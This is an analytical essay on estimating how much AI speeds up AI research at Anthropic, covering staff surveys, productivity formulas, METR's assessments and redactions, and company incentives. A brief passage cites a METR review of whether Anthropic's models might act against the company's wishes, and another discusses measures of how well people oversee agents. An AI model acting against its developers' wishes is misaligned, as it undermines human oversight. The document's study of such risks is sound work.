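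The title and opening line of the survey also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A label above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers this framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems. It is more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether staff can judge such things accurately, which its own trials led it to doubt. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any field of research.

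METR suspects that AI company staff overstate their own speedup, but it also found several ways in which a survey could lead them to understate what a model can do. The two surveys of early 2026 are compatible, because a model can make researchers several times as fast without being able to replace any of them. METR criticised the February risk report for largely overlooking that possibility.

### Novelty, memory and the choice of respondent

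Companies often survey staff around the release of a model, when nobody has used it for long. Staff may overrate the model at first because its early successes on tasks the old one failed are easy to remember, while its subtler mistakes may not surface for weeks. They can also underrate it, as some developers did in late 2025. METR is especially sceptical when staff who have barely used a model estimate the most it could do with better software.

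To say how much faster they are with AI, people have to know how long the work would take without it, and fewer of them have recent experience of working that way. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. People who don't remember how long something took by hand will probably guess, and they may compare AI with an unusually slow day.

Respondents to METR's survey estimated their March 2025 speedup from memory. Their median estimate of 1.3x is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, though the trial measured a slowdown. Most of the respondents were different people doing different work, so they may really have been faster. But it's also possible that they overestimated their speedup at the time and still hadn't noticed a year later.

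Who takes part can bias surveys upward and trials downward. AI enthusiasts are probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about AI, and some surveys include only heavy users. But enthusiasts refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI. Some of the difference between the large speedups in surveys and the small ones in METR's second trial may therefore come from who took part. The speedup for typical developers could easily lie between the two.

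### Asking better questions

METR mainly advises asking about value and defining it carefully. The question "How much faster are you?" leaves people to choose which tasks to compare. They are less likely to misread a question about how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. A company could also ask people to list last week's work and mark what they would have done without AI. It could then calculate separate speedups for those tasks and the new ones, and the gap between the two would show how much the mix of tasks had changed.

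METR would also ask managers, or people who study productivity at the company, because they may be less biased and better able to judge what the work is worth. But they see less of how long the work takes, and a manager who has approved a large AI budget has a reason to think it well spent. Redwood's author cares less about a representative sample and would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the different meanings of uplift. Their answers would be less ambiguous, but people who spend a lot of time thinking about AI forecasts may share the same mistaken assumptions. It would be sensible to ask both groups and publish the results separately.

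For questions about risk, METR recommends letting people give any percentage, wording the questions neutrally, and reporting how long each person has used the model. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. In March 2027, for example, METR could check whether people who forecast 2.5x in 2026 report that figure. This would test whether their answers are consistent, but consistent answers could still be wrong.

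A more demanding method is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. METR suggests asking employers as well. A researcher who claims to be four times as productive with AI should ask for a very large payment.

### A test that would settle it

An AI company could check its researchers' estimates of their own speedup by timing their work with and without AI. Managers would list work that needs doing whether or not AI is available, so that nobody could hold back the tasks AI does best. Each researcher would estimate how long the list would take with and without AI. The company would then randomly choose who works without AI for two weeks. It would time the whole list so that it didn't have to time each task separately when people run several agents at once. Reviewers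 who did not know which researchers had used AI would judge the quality of the work.

The test can be small because the claims are far apart. On work that takes 100 minutes by hand, a fourfold speedup leaves 25 minutes, while Redwood's 1.55x leaves about 65. On the same scale, METR's first trial, with only 16 developers, produced an interval from 102 to 139 minutes, or about 17% either side of its estimate. A company trial could be several times less precise and still have a reasonable chance of distinguishing 4x from 1.55x. A company can also make participation part of the job, which METR could not do with volunteers. If the company's researchers are four times as fast with AI, two weeks without it would greatly reduce their output, but only a small group would have to take part.

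A speedup of about 4x on the managers' list would show that staff had judged their speedup on their old tasks well, and that Redwood's guess was much too low. If the speedup was about 1.5x, the company could repeat the test with tasks that researchers had recently chosen for themselves. A result near 4x there would mean that their estimate was right, but for a different set of tasks. If it was again about 1.5x, they would have been wrong about their own speed, as the developers were in 2025.

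## Why a large speedup for researchers means a smaller one for progress

Even if such a test confirmed a fourfold speedup, Anthropic's models would not improve four times as fast. AI speeds up some parts of a researcher's job much more than others, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and part of the improvement in each new model comes from a bigger training run. Staff can therefore accurately report a large speedup while test scores rise only modestly faster.

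### When only part of a job gets faster

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI writes all the code instantly, the same work still takes half a week, so the researcher becomes at most twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a fraction f of a job s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With half the job going eight times as fast, the result is 1.78x. A fourfold speedup is possible only if AI speeds up at least three quarters of the job.

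Todd reasoned this way in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on 14-hour tasks but reached 80% only on one-hour tasks, and most research is messier than METR's tasks. He thought such a model would let researchers automate less than half their work, which should make them less than twice as productive. He made an exception for researchers who can switch to projects that use huge amounts of basic engineering.

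That exception matters because Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the researcher in the example could use at most twice as much code, because the other work would then take up the whole week. At Anthropic, code output per person rose eightfold, so either much of the new code is of little use, or extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For instance, a researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

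### Two formulas for a researcher's output

The simplest formula that allows for this is called Cobb-Douglas:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was half, producing eight times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by √8, or 2.83. The result is below 8 because each additional piece of code adds less to output than the last, and above 2 because the other work does not strictly limit output.

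A more general formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ describes how easily code can replace other work. When σ is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values, either can largely replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

### Eight times as much code

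*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa's July 2026 note used a version with a baseline of 2021 to 2024. The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it could be far from a typical contributor's increase.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows σ, so Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply under a range of values for it. He assumed that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, that AI helps with nothing else, and that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done.

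| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes from row to row because researchers benefit more from a given speedup in the rows where the speedup is smaller. When σ is 0.5, extra code is of limited use, so researchers move most of their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they must be coding 23 times as fast, and they gain mainly from the time this frees. When σ is 2, extra code is very useful, so they spend most of their time coding, and a 4.8x speedup is enough to explain the eightfold output.

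These two effects cancel almost exactly by coincidence. For small changes in σ around 1, they cancel when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output rose sixteenfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.2x for a σ of 0.5 and 4.9x for a σ of 2. So Kwa's method will become less precise as Anthropic's code output grows, unless the company also publishes how its researchers spend their time.

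### How much of the new code is worth having

Uncertainty about the code's value matters much more than σ. AI helps most with code where mistakes do little harm, which is often the least valuable code. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less, the uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI pads Anthropic's code by a factor of about 1.8, the middle of that range, real output has risen about 4.4 times, and the uplift is between 1.8x and 2.1x.

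The timing suggests that padding is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier. Even if the first 2.5-fold rise was all padding, the further 3.2-fold rise would imply an uplift of about 1.8x.

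Some of the code may work but contribute almost nothing to research. At METR, people have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa argues that such code must have some value. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a job that would take 25 hours by hand presumably thinks it is worth an hour of normal work, so the code is worth at least 4% of what 25 hours of normal coding would produce. But this assumes that people spend their time sensibly, and Kwa admits that some may write code with AI because it is fun.

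The uplift can fall below 2x without extreme assumptions. If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, an eightfold rise in code shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift falls to 1.6x. Anthropic's engineers also write code for its products, which may please customers without improving the next model.

Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. Based on the code figures, an uplift between about 1.6x and 3x is plausible for spring 2026, well below the median of about 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in March.

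### From faster research to better models

Cotra treats the better algorithms that researchers look for as "compute multipliers" because they let a company get more out of the same chips. In her account, a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gains from all these algorithms.

Suppose effective compute doubles three times a year, twice because of better algorithms and once because of larger training runs. To make progress twice as fast, a company needs six doublings a year. If only one still comes from larger training runs, five have to come from better algorithms, so algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms and training runs had each accounted for one doubling at the start, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's range for this step is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size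 of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress in a Cobb-Douglas model is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With no extra compute, AI therefore has to multiply labour by four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

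The same steps also work forwards, from uplift to overall pace. The October polls at Anthropic gave an uplift of about 12x, and the square root of 12 is about 3.5. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress, the overall pace is ⅔ × 3.5 + ⅓, or about 2.6 times the old one. If they supply half, it is about 2.2 times. The last two columns of this table apply this calculation to other estimates and compare it with the one Ryan Greenblatt set out in April in the Redwood Research post.

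| Researcher uplift | Where it comes from | Overall pace, Cotra's steps | Overall pace, Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.1 to 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2.8x | Kwa's simple estimate, spring | 1.3 to 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 4x | Anthropic's survey, March | 1.5 to 1.7x | 1.8x |
| 12x | Anthropic's Slack polls, October | 2.2 to 2.6x | 2.9x |

METR's estimates imply that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. By Cotra's steps, that would require a researcher uplift of between 4x and 6x. An uplift far below 12x could therefore account for the measured curve, but one of 1.55x would explain only a small part of it.

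These conversions only work for the kind of uplift Cotra means, as if each researcher had ten days to work in for every calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would help much less. Some forecasters assume that multiplying the number of researchers by some factor helps only as much as speeding each one up by the square root of that factor. If Anthropic's staff meant that AI was like having twelve times as many colleagues, their 12x would equal a speedup of about 3.5x, and progress would be only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

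The square root also applies only if compute for experiments grows no faster than before. If labour and compute both rise twelvefold, algorithms improve twelve times as fast. If Anthropic also expanded its compute for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, a smaller uplift for researchers is enough to explain the same acceleration.

### How much uplift a doubling needs

Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress range from 3.5x to 40x, partly because they differ on which measure of progress has to double.

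Kwa's figure is 3.5x. He uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but calculates only the pace of research and leaves out training runs. He also leaves them out when he converts a 2.8x uplift into a 1.8x speedup. The table above includes them, which is why it gives only 1.5x for the same uplift. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so the calculation that includes training runs is the better comparison.

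Greenblatt includes training runs and attributes about a third of progress to them, so algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3x. He thinks the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would require about 8x. These figures and Cotra's range of four to nine are close, given how little anyone knows about the exponents.

Anthropic gave a much higher estimate of the uplift needed to double overall progress. In April, when its staff reported a 4x uplift, the company wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times what it observed. If it meant 40x in Greenblatt's sense, the estimate implies an exponent of only about 0.25 for labour. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that, but he points out that Anthropic may have meant a survey result of 40x, which could correspond to a much smaller real uplift. The company has not published the calculation.

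The result depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 3.7x with an exponent of 0.7 and 21x with 0.3. The reported 12x uplift would make overall progress 4.1 times as fast as before with 0.7 and 1.7 times as fast with 0.3. The 1.7 figure is almost exactly what METR's estimates imply for AI, so a twelvefold speedup and METR's measurement can both be right if compute matters more to research than Cotra and Greenblatt assume.

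Labour and compute might also be harder to substitute for each other than the Cobb-Douglas formula implies. If σ is 0.5 and the two start out equally important, the CES formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the job sped up. Algorithms can then improve at most twice as fast, and overall progress can be at most 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, however fast researchers become. METR's central estimate for AI is at that ceiling, so the acceleration so far does not rule out a severe bottleneck. If AI tripled the rate of progress without extra compute, that would rule it out.

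Researchers have described compute as a bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labour and estimated how much sooner ten years of normal progress would arrive. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more thinking would not speed things up enormously. These are opinions about an imagined situation, and better researchers might need fewer experiments. But the interviewees deal with limited compute every day, so their opinions carry some weight.

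*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats progress as even more dependent on compute. It assumes that spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it concludes that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. In one projection based on OpenAI's spending plans, slower growth in compute means that AI can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than it otherwise would.

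But many other models fit the steady past trend equally well. Staff, compute for experiments and training runs all grew together in those years, so nobody can tell from the trend alone how much each contributed. The model also assumes there is no software-only feedback loop, so its forecast is not evidence against one.

### Harder ideas and slower models

The calculations so far give the pace when AI starts to help, before researchers use up the easy ideas. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasting models that capture these diminishing returns with semi-endogenous growth, an idea from economics. In these models, algorithms improve at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. If effort jumps and then returns to its old growth rate, progress speeds up for a while and then slows to its old pace.

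If researcher uplift rises to 12x and stays there, AI progress would therefore end up ahead of its earlier trend but eventually return to its earlier pace. For progress to stay twice as fast, the uplift has to keep growing.

Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed to double the pace may have risen from 4–9x to about 10x. A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose research effort, counting labour and compute equally, normally grows by 40% a year, just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. To keep them improving 2.5 times as fast, effort has to grow by about 130% a year. If staff and compute still grow at the old rate, AI has to supply the rest, so the required uplift must grow 2.7-fold each year. It starts at 6.3x and reaches 10x after six months and 17x after a year.

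The limited evidence suggests that uplift has been growing at least that fast. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the example, uplift has to grow only by a factor of 1.4 in four months. The pilot used one task that is mostly coding, so growth for research as a whole could be slower. The rise from 4x to 12x in Anthropic's own figures is also faster than required, though the two surveys asked different questions.

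Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds from historical data that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing. If AI systems did all the research, doubling software efficiency would let a company run about twice as many of them on the same chips. Their additional research would then more than double efficiency again, so this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. The loop assumes full automation, which no company has reached, and Forethought lists the fixed supply of compute as one of two major obstacles.

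Staff reports and test scores can also differ because of the delay between doing research and scoring its results. Researchers test an idea on small models, check that it works on larger ones and include it in a training run before anyone can score the result. When Anthropic's staff reported 12x in October, they were describing research whose results would mostly appear in later models.

If the delay is six months, the October scores reflect April's uplift, when staff had recently reported about 4x. In the table above, a 4x uplift corresponds to an overall pace 1.5 to 1.8 times the old one, which fits METR's estimate for AI much better than 12x does.

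The delay can also lead people to underestimate AI's effect. In April, Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the jump at Mythos Preview, earlier models would have been responsible, so the jump was weak evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt draws the opposite conclusion, that if weaker models could speed up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up more. Anthropic is right about the cause of the jump, but Greenblatt's point matters more for predicting future progress.

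### If the fourfold gain were real

In April, Greenblatt expected an automated coder in four years and AI that matches human researchers at AI research in five. If he believed Anthropic had a true fourfold uplift, he would shorten these estimates to about 1.3 and 2.5 years.

By his formula, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. That alone would shorten a four-year wait only to about 2.3 years, even if he had previously expected no speedup. Most of the change in his forecast comes from his inference that if today's AI is already that useful, it must be closer to automating research than he had thought, so less progress remains. A person could therefore accept that test scores are rising hardly any faster than before and still have good reason to expect automation much sooner.

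Many employees can work four times as fast while their company speeds up much less. Suppose an experiment takes four days to write, two days to review and four days to run. If AI makes the writing and reviewing four times as fast, the experiment takes 5.5 days instead of ten. That is a speedup of 1.8x, although the people who wrote and reviewed it truthfully report 4x. People who have just received a new model may also think first of the tasks it speeds up, and only later notice what now limits their pace.

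This is a good reason to doubt that a survey can establish a fourfold uplift, but it doesn't weaken Greenblatt's argument. He defines uplift as a gain in the whole company's productivity, so his figure already includes the effect of delays between colleagues. His formula then accounts for time spent waiting for compute.

Companies can also work around a bottleneck. If reviewing is slow, managers can move people from writing to reviewing, and if experiments take too long to run, researchers can use some of the time they save to choose better ones. These changes take time, so the company's speedup may keep growing for months after employees first notice that they are working faster. The changes also can't remove every limit. For example, they won't shorten a training run that needs two months on the available chips.

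### Measurements that would fix the exponents

A company could measure these quantities fairly directly. To find out how much its researchers gain from AI, it could start by surveying how they spend their time. In Kwa's calculation, the share of time spent coding is 17% if σ is 0.5 and 83% if σ is 2, so even a rough survey would detect the difference. To measure padding, the company could take samples of old human code and new AI code, have a model delete every line it can without changing what the programs do, and compare how much is left.

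METR's fixed task measures the combined effect of faster coding and everything else that people do with AI in eight hours. If METR repeated the task with each new model and included a group without AI, it would get a series of uplift estimates that don't depend on anyone's opinion. METR would need several tasks, including some that mostly involve deciding which experiment to run, because a single coding task probably overstates the uplift for research as a whole.

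The exponents are harder to measure because labour and compute normally grow together. The best method would be to change one while holding the other fixed. A company could double the experiment compute of randomly chosen research teams for three months, then measure how much their discoveries reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. With Greenblatt's exponents, these teams should make progress 1.37 times as fast as the others. The figure would be 1.23 if compute's exponent is 0.3, and 1.62 if it is 0.7. Research results vary so much that a handful of teams would be too few to distinguish these cases, but a large company might be able to over several rounds.

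The exponents are easier to estimate from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly between labour and compute, and Cobb-Douglas is right, the share spent on each should equal its exponent. Anthropic has published figures on how it divides its compute, and adding the cost of staff and of running AI agents would give a first estimate. Repeating the estimate every quarter would also test the formula, because under Cobb-Douglas the shares should stay constant as AI makes labour cheaper. If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the share spent on compute for experiments should grow.

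## What companies say and what outsiders can check

Only AI companies can make most of these measurements, so outsiders depend heavily on what the companies publish. A company's claim that progress has sped up is stronger evidence if the company knows things outsiders don't, but less so if it would likely have made the same claim even if progress hadn't sped up.

### Why insiders may notice first

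Company staff use new models before the public does. On its chart of code output, Anthropic marks two dates for Claude Mythos Preview, one for internal access and one for release. Some models are never released, but an evaluator can still place them on the same timeline by using the day when most employees got access, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment.

If a company always releases its models three months after staff start using them, the public curve has the same slope as the internal one, but every change appears three months late. In the earlier example, detecting a doubling took between six and seven months of new models, so outsiders would need nine or ten months.

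A changing delay is more misleading than a constant one. Suppose the internal models gain a steady 15 points a year, and over one year the company cuts the delay from five months to two. The public sees 15 months of progress in 12, a gain of almost 19 points, and concludes that progress has sped up by a quarter. If the delay grows from two months to five instead, the public sees nine months of progress, or about 11 points.

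Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated ratio of the new slope to the old one only slightly, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. More importantly, those models helped distinguish a trend break from a single jump at Mythos Preview, since the public models fit both. Only later readings can show which occurred, so the newest models are the most informative, but the public can't see them. Adding three months of unreleased models to nine months of public ones cuts the error in the slope by about 35%, according to the formula for that error.

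Staff may also get more out of the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Whatever the exact number, an employee who can run hundreds of agents on a problem has a different experience from a customer who runs one.

But a company can be the first to notice a speedup without knowing what caused it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. When a company says its models are improving faster because of AI, the claim that they are improving faster deserves more trust than the claim about why.

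### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models, covering February to July. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this factor as relative to how fast the work would go without AI.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

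The two versions don't contradict each other, but Anthropic could have used the public wording for a speedup of 1.3, 1.6 or 1.97. At 1.3, a year produces about as much progress as 16 months used to, and at 1.97 it produces almost as much as two years did. METR calculated the 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

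METR is right about this. Anthropic's threshold for concern is a doubling of the pace, so people reading the report mainly wanted to know how close the company was. They learned that Anthropic thought it was below the threshold, but not that it was very close and unsure whether it had crossed. In Anthropic's defence, its best guess was below two, and some readers would have taken "roughly two" as an announcement that it had crossed the threshold. It could have avoided both problems by publishing its central estimate and a range.

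Anthropic was frank in other parts of the report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated safeguard, which made it less confident about chemical and biological risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing much that it did not have to, assuming it had not left out the worst. The public knows about the private estimate only because Anthropic showed it to METR and did not redact it from METR's review.

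Other Anthropic figures probably err in the opposite direction. The company wrote that its eightfold rise in code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". So we can't correct the company's claims by always adjusting them in the same direction.

Anthropic's statements can also be right for reasons it did not give. After reviewing the February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later. Someone who simply trusted Anthropic would have been right, but would have had no good way of knowing that.

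### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A company about to sell shares gains if investors expect rapid progress. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic published its self-reported, unaudited figures on code and coding ability a few days after it filed to go public. Customers choosing a supplier for several years may prefer the one whose models are improving fastest, and many researchers want to work where the best models are. An executive who wants the whole industry to slow down also has a reason to emphasise how fast it is moving.

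Companies have equally good reasons to play a speedup down. Crossing a threshold in its own safety policy can commit a company to expensive precautions and attract regulators. Rivals who learn that a competitor has found something may work out what it is. A company may also worry about frightening the public, or looking foolish if the speedup turns out to be a blip.

None of this shows that anybody at Anthropic or OpenAI skewed a number. People often tell the truth despite strong reasons to exaggerate, and having no such reasons doesn't prevent mistakes. Incentives matter because they affect how surprising a statement is. An announcement that a company had good reasons not to make is better evidence than a boast.

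It isn't always obvious which kind of statement one is reading. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, a statement Cotra quotes. It can look like an admission because it invites scrutiny. But companies use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there carries less risk for the company than it would elsewhere. Some investors would also see it as very good news.

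### How far one announcement should move a belief

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that progress at some company has reached an inflection point. The company would announce one with probability 0.9 if it were real and with probability 0.6 if it were not, perhaps because its staff are enthusiastic about every new model. The company makes the announcement. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief should become

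(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39%.

The announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the inflection point is real as if it is not, so it raises the probability that the inflection point is real by only nine percentage points. The table compares this with two other cases.

| What happens | Probability if real | Probability if not | A 30% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
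| The talkative company announces an inflection point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The talkative company stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| A cautious company announces an inflection point | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% |

The talkative company's silence is much more informative than its announcement, because the company rarely stays silent. The cautious company's announcement is strong evidence of an inflection point because the company would seldom make the claim falsely, even though it would fail to announce four in ten real ones.

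These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a long enough record of such announcements to estimate the real ones. But a listener can still ask what a company would have said if progress had stayed on trend. If it would have said more or less the same thing, the statement should change the listener's view of whether progress has sped up very little.

Repeating the announcement should not change the estimate. If ten news sites report it, someone who treats each story as new evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and ends up 96% sure. But if the sites all copied the same announcement, the right answer is still 39%, because they would have run the same stories whether or not it was true. A story adds evidence only if the reporter found something out, for example by talking to employees who disagreed with the announcement.

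If a second company has the same habits as the first and decides independently, its announcement raises the belief from 39% to 49%. But companies watch each other, and if the second would match any rival's claim of faster progress, its announcement leaves the belief at 39%.

Much of what people read in November, including news reports, blog posts and revised forecasts, drew on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which in turn drew on data Anthropic had supplied. METR's assessment still added a great deal. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of finding a large acceleration if there was one, and a 20% chance if there wasn't. Its finding would then raise the estimated probability of a large acceleration from 39% to 66%. Forecasts revised because of METR's assessment would not change that estimate further, unless the forecasters had also found errors in METR's analysis or had evidence of their own.

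### What METR saw but could not publish

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions at Anthropic, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR wrote that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

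METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are also missing. Readers can therefore follow at least the outline of the argument that Anthropic sped up, but they have to take METR's word for the cause, which determines whether the acceleration is likely to feed on itself.

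Anthropic's reason is plausible. A figure for how much each stage of training had improved would show rivals where to put their effort, so anyone who fears a race between AI companies should want it kept secret. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them on these grounds. But a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing number, and readers would have no way to tell. METR could tell because it saw the numbers, but it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

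The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied a lot during the autumn. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 shortly before the model's release (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes.

| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
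|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any of it; redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data, about fifteen interviews, no use of the unreleased models | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the best evidence |

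Anthropic's terms for METR were most restrictive in October, when Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing from that review. The terms were better in November, but the published review left out far more, presumably because METR had seen much more sensitive material. The contract alone therefore doesn't show how much is missing, so evaluators have to state it, as METR did.

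Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so the change did not suppress a finding.

### The figures companies now publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both began publishing more about their research in September 2026. Anthropic released measures of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as hoping to narrow the gap between what AI companies and the public know.

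The figure that attracted the most attention was the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic distinguishes work that AI leads, where it makes more of the consequential decisions, from work on which it collaborates with people.

This figure measures delegation and is a poor guide to how much research speeds up. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it also helped a lot with the other 74%, the speedup could be several times larger. If it led its projects badly, the speedup could be smaller. Anthropic could make the figure much more useful by repeating the measurement every quarter with the same definitions, because a steep rise would show that people were handing over decisions as well as tasks.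 But Anthropic expects all three measures to shift if companies agree to slow down, so a change might reflect policy rather than ability.

The oversight measure relates to pace only indirectly, since agents save less time when people check their work closely. Anthropic describes compute as one of the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify. That is probably true of total compute, because chips and electricity leave invoices and meter readings. It is harder to verify how a company uses that compute, because the same chips can run experiments in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Outsiders would need to know how compute is divided between these uses to tell whether compute for experiments explains the speedup.

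OpenAI reports how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates a success rate of 23% in March and 46% in October. Researchers wanted these tasks done, which is a large advantage over a benchmark. But they also chose which tasks to hand over, and a change in those choices can change the rate even if the agents stay the same.

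Agents' success rate can rise without the agents improving if researchers learn what they are good at and give them more easy tasks. Suppose agents complete 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. They succeed 22% of the time if one task in five is easy, and 46% of the time if three in five are. The figures could also understate improvement. OpenAI found that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, and the two-to-four-hour tasks may have become harder too. OpenAI could find out by keeping a few hundred of the March tasks and giving them to every new model.

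A doubled success rate also isn't evidence of acceleration, because it compares only two measurements. They show that agents improved between March and October, but we would need at least three to tell whether agents are improving faster than before.

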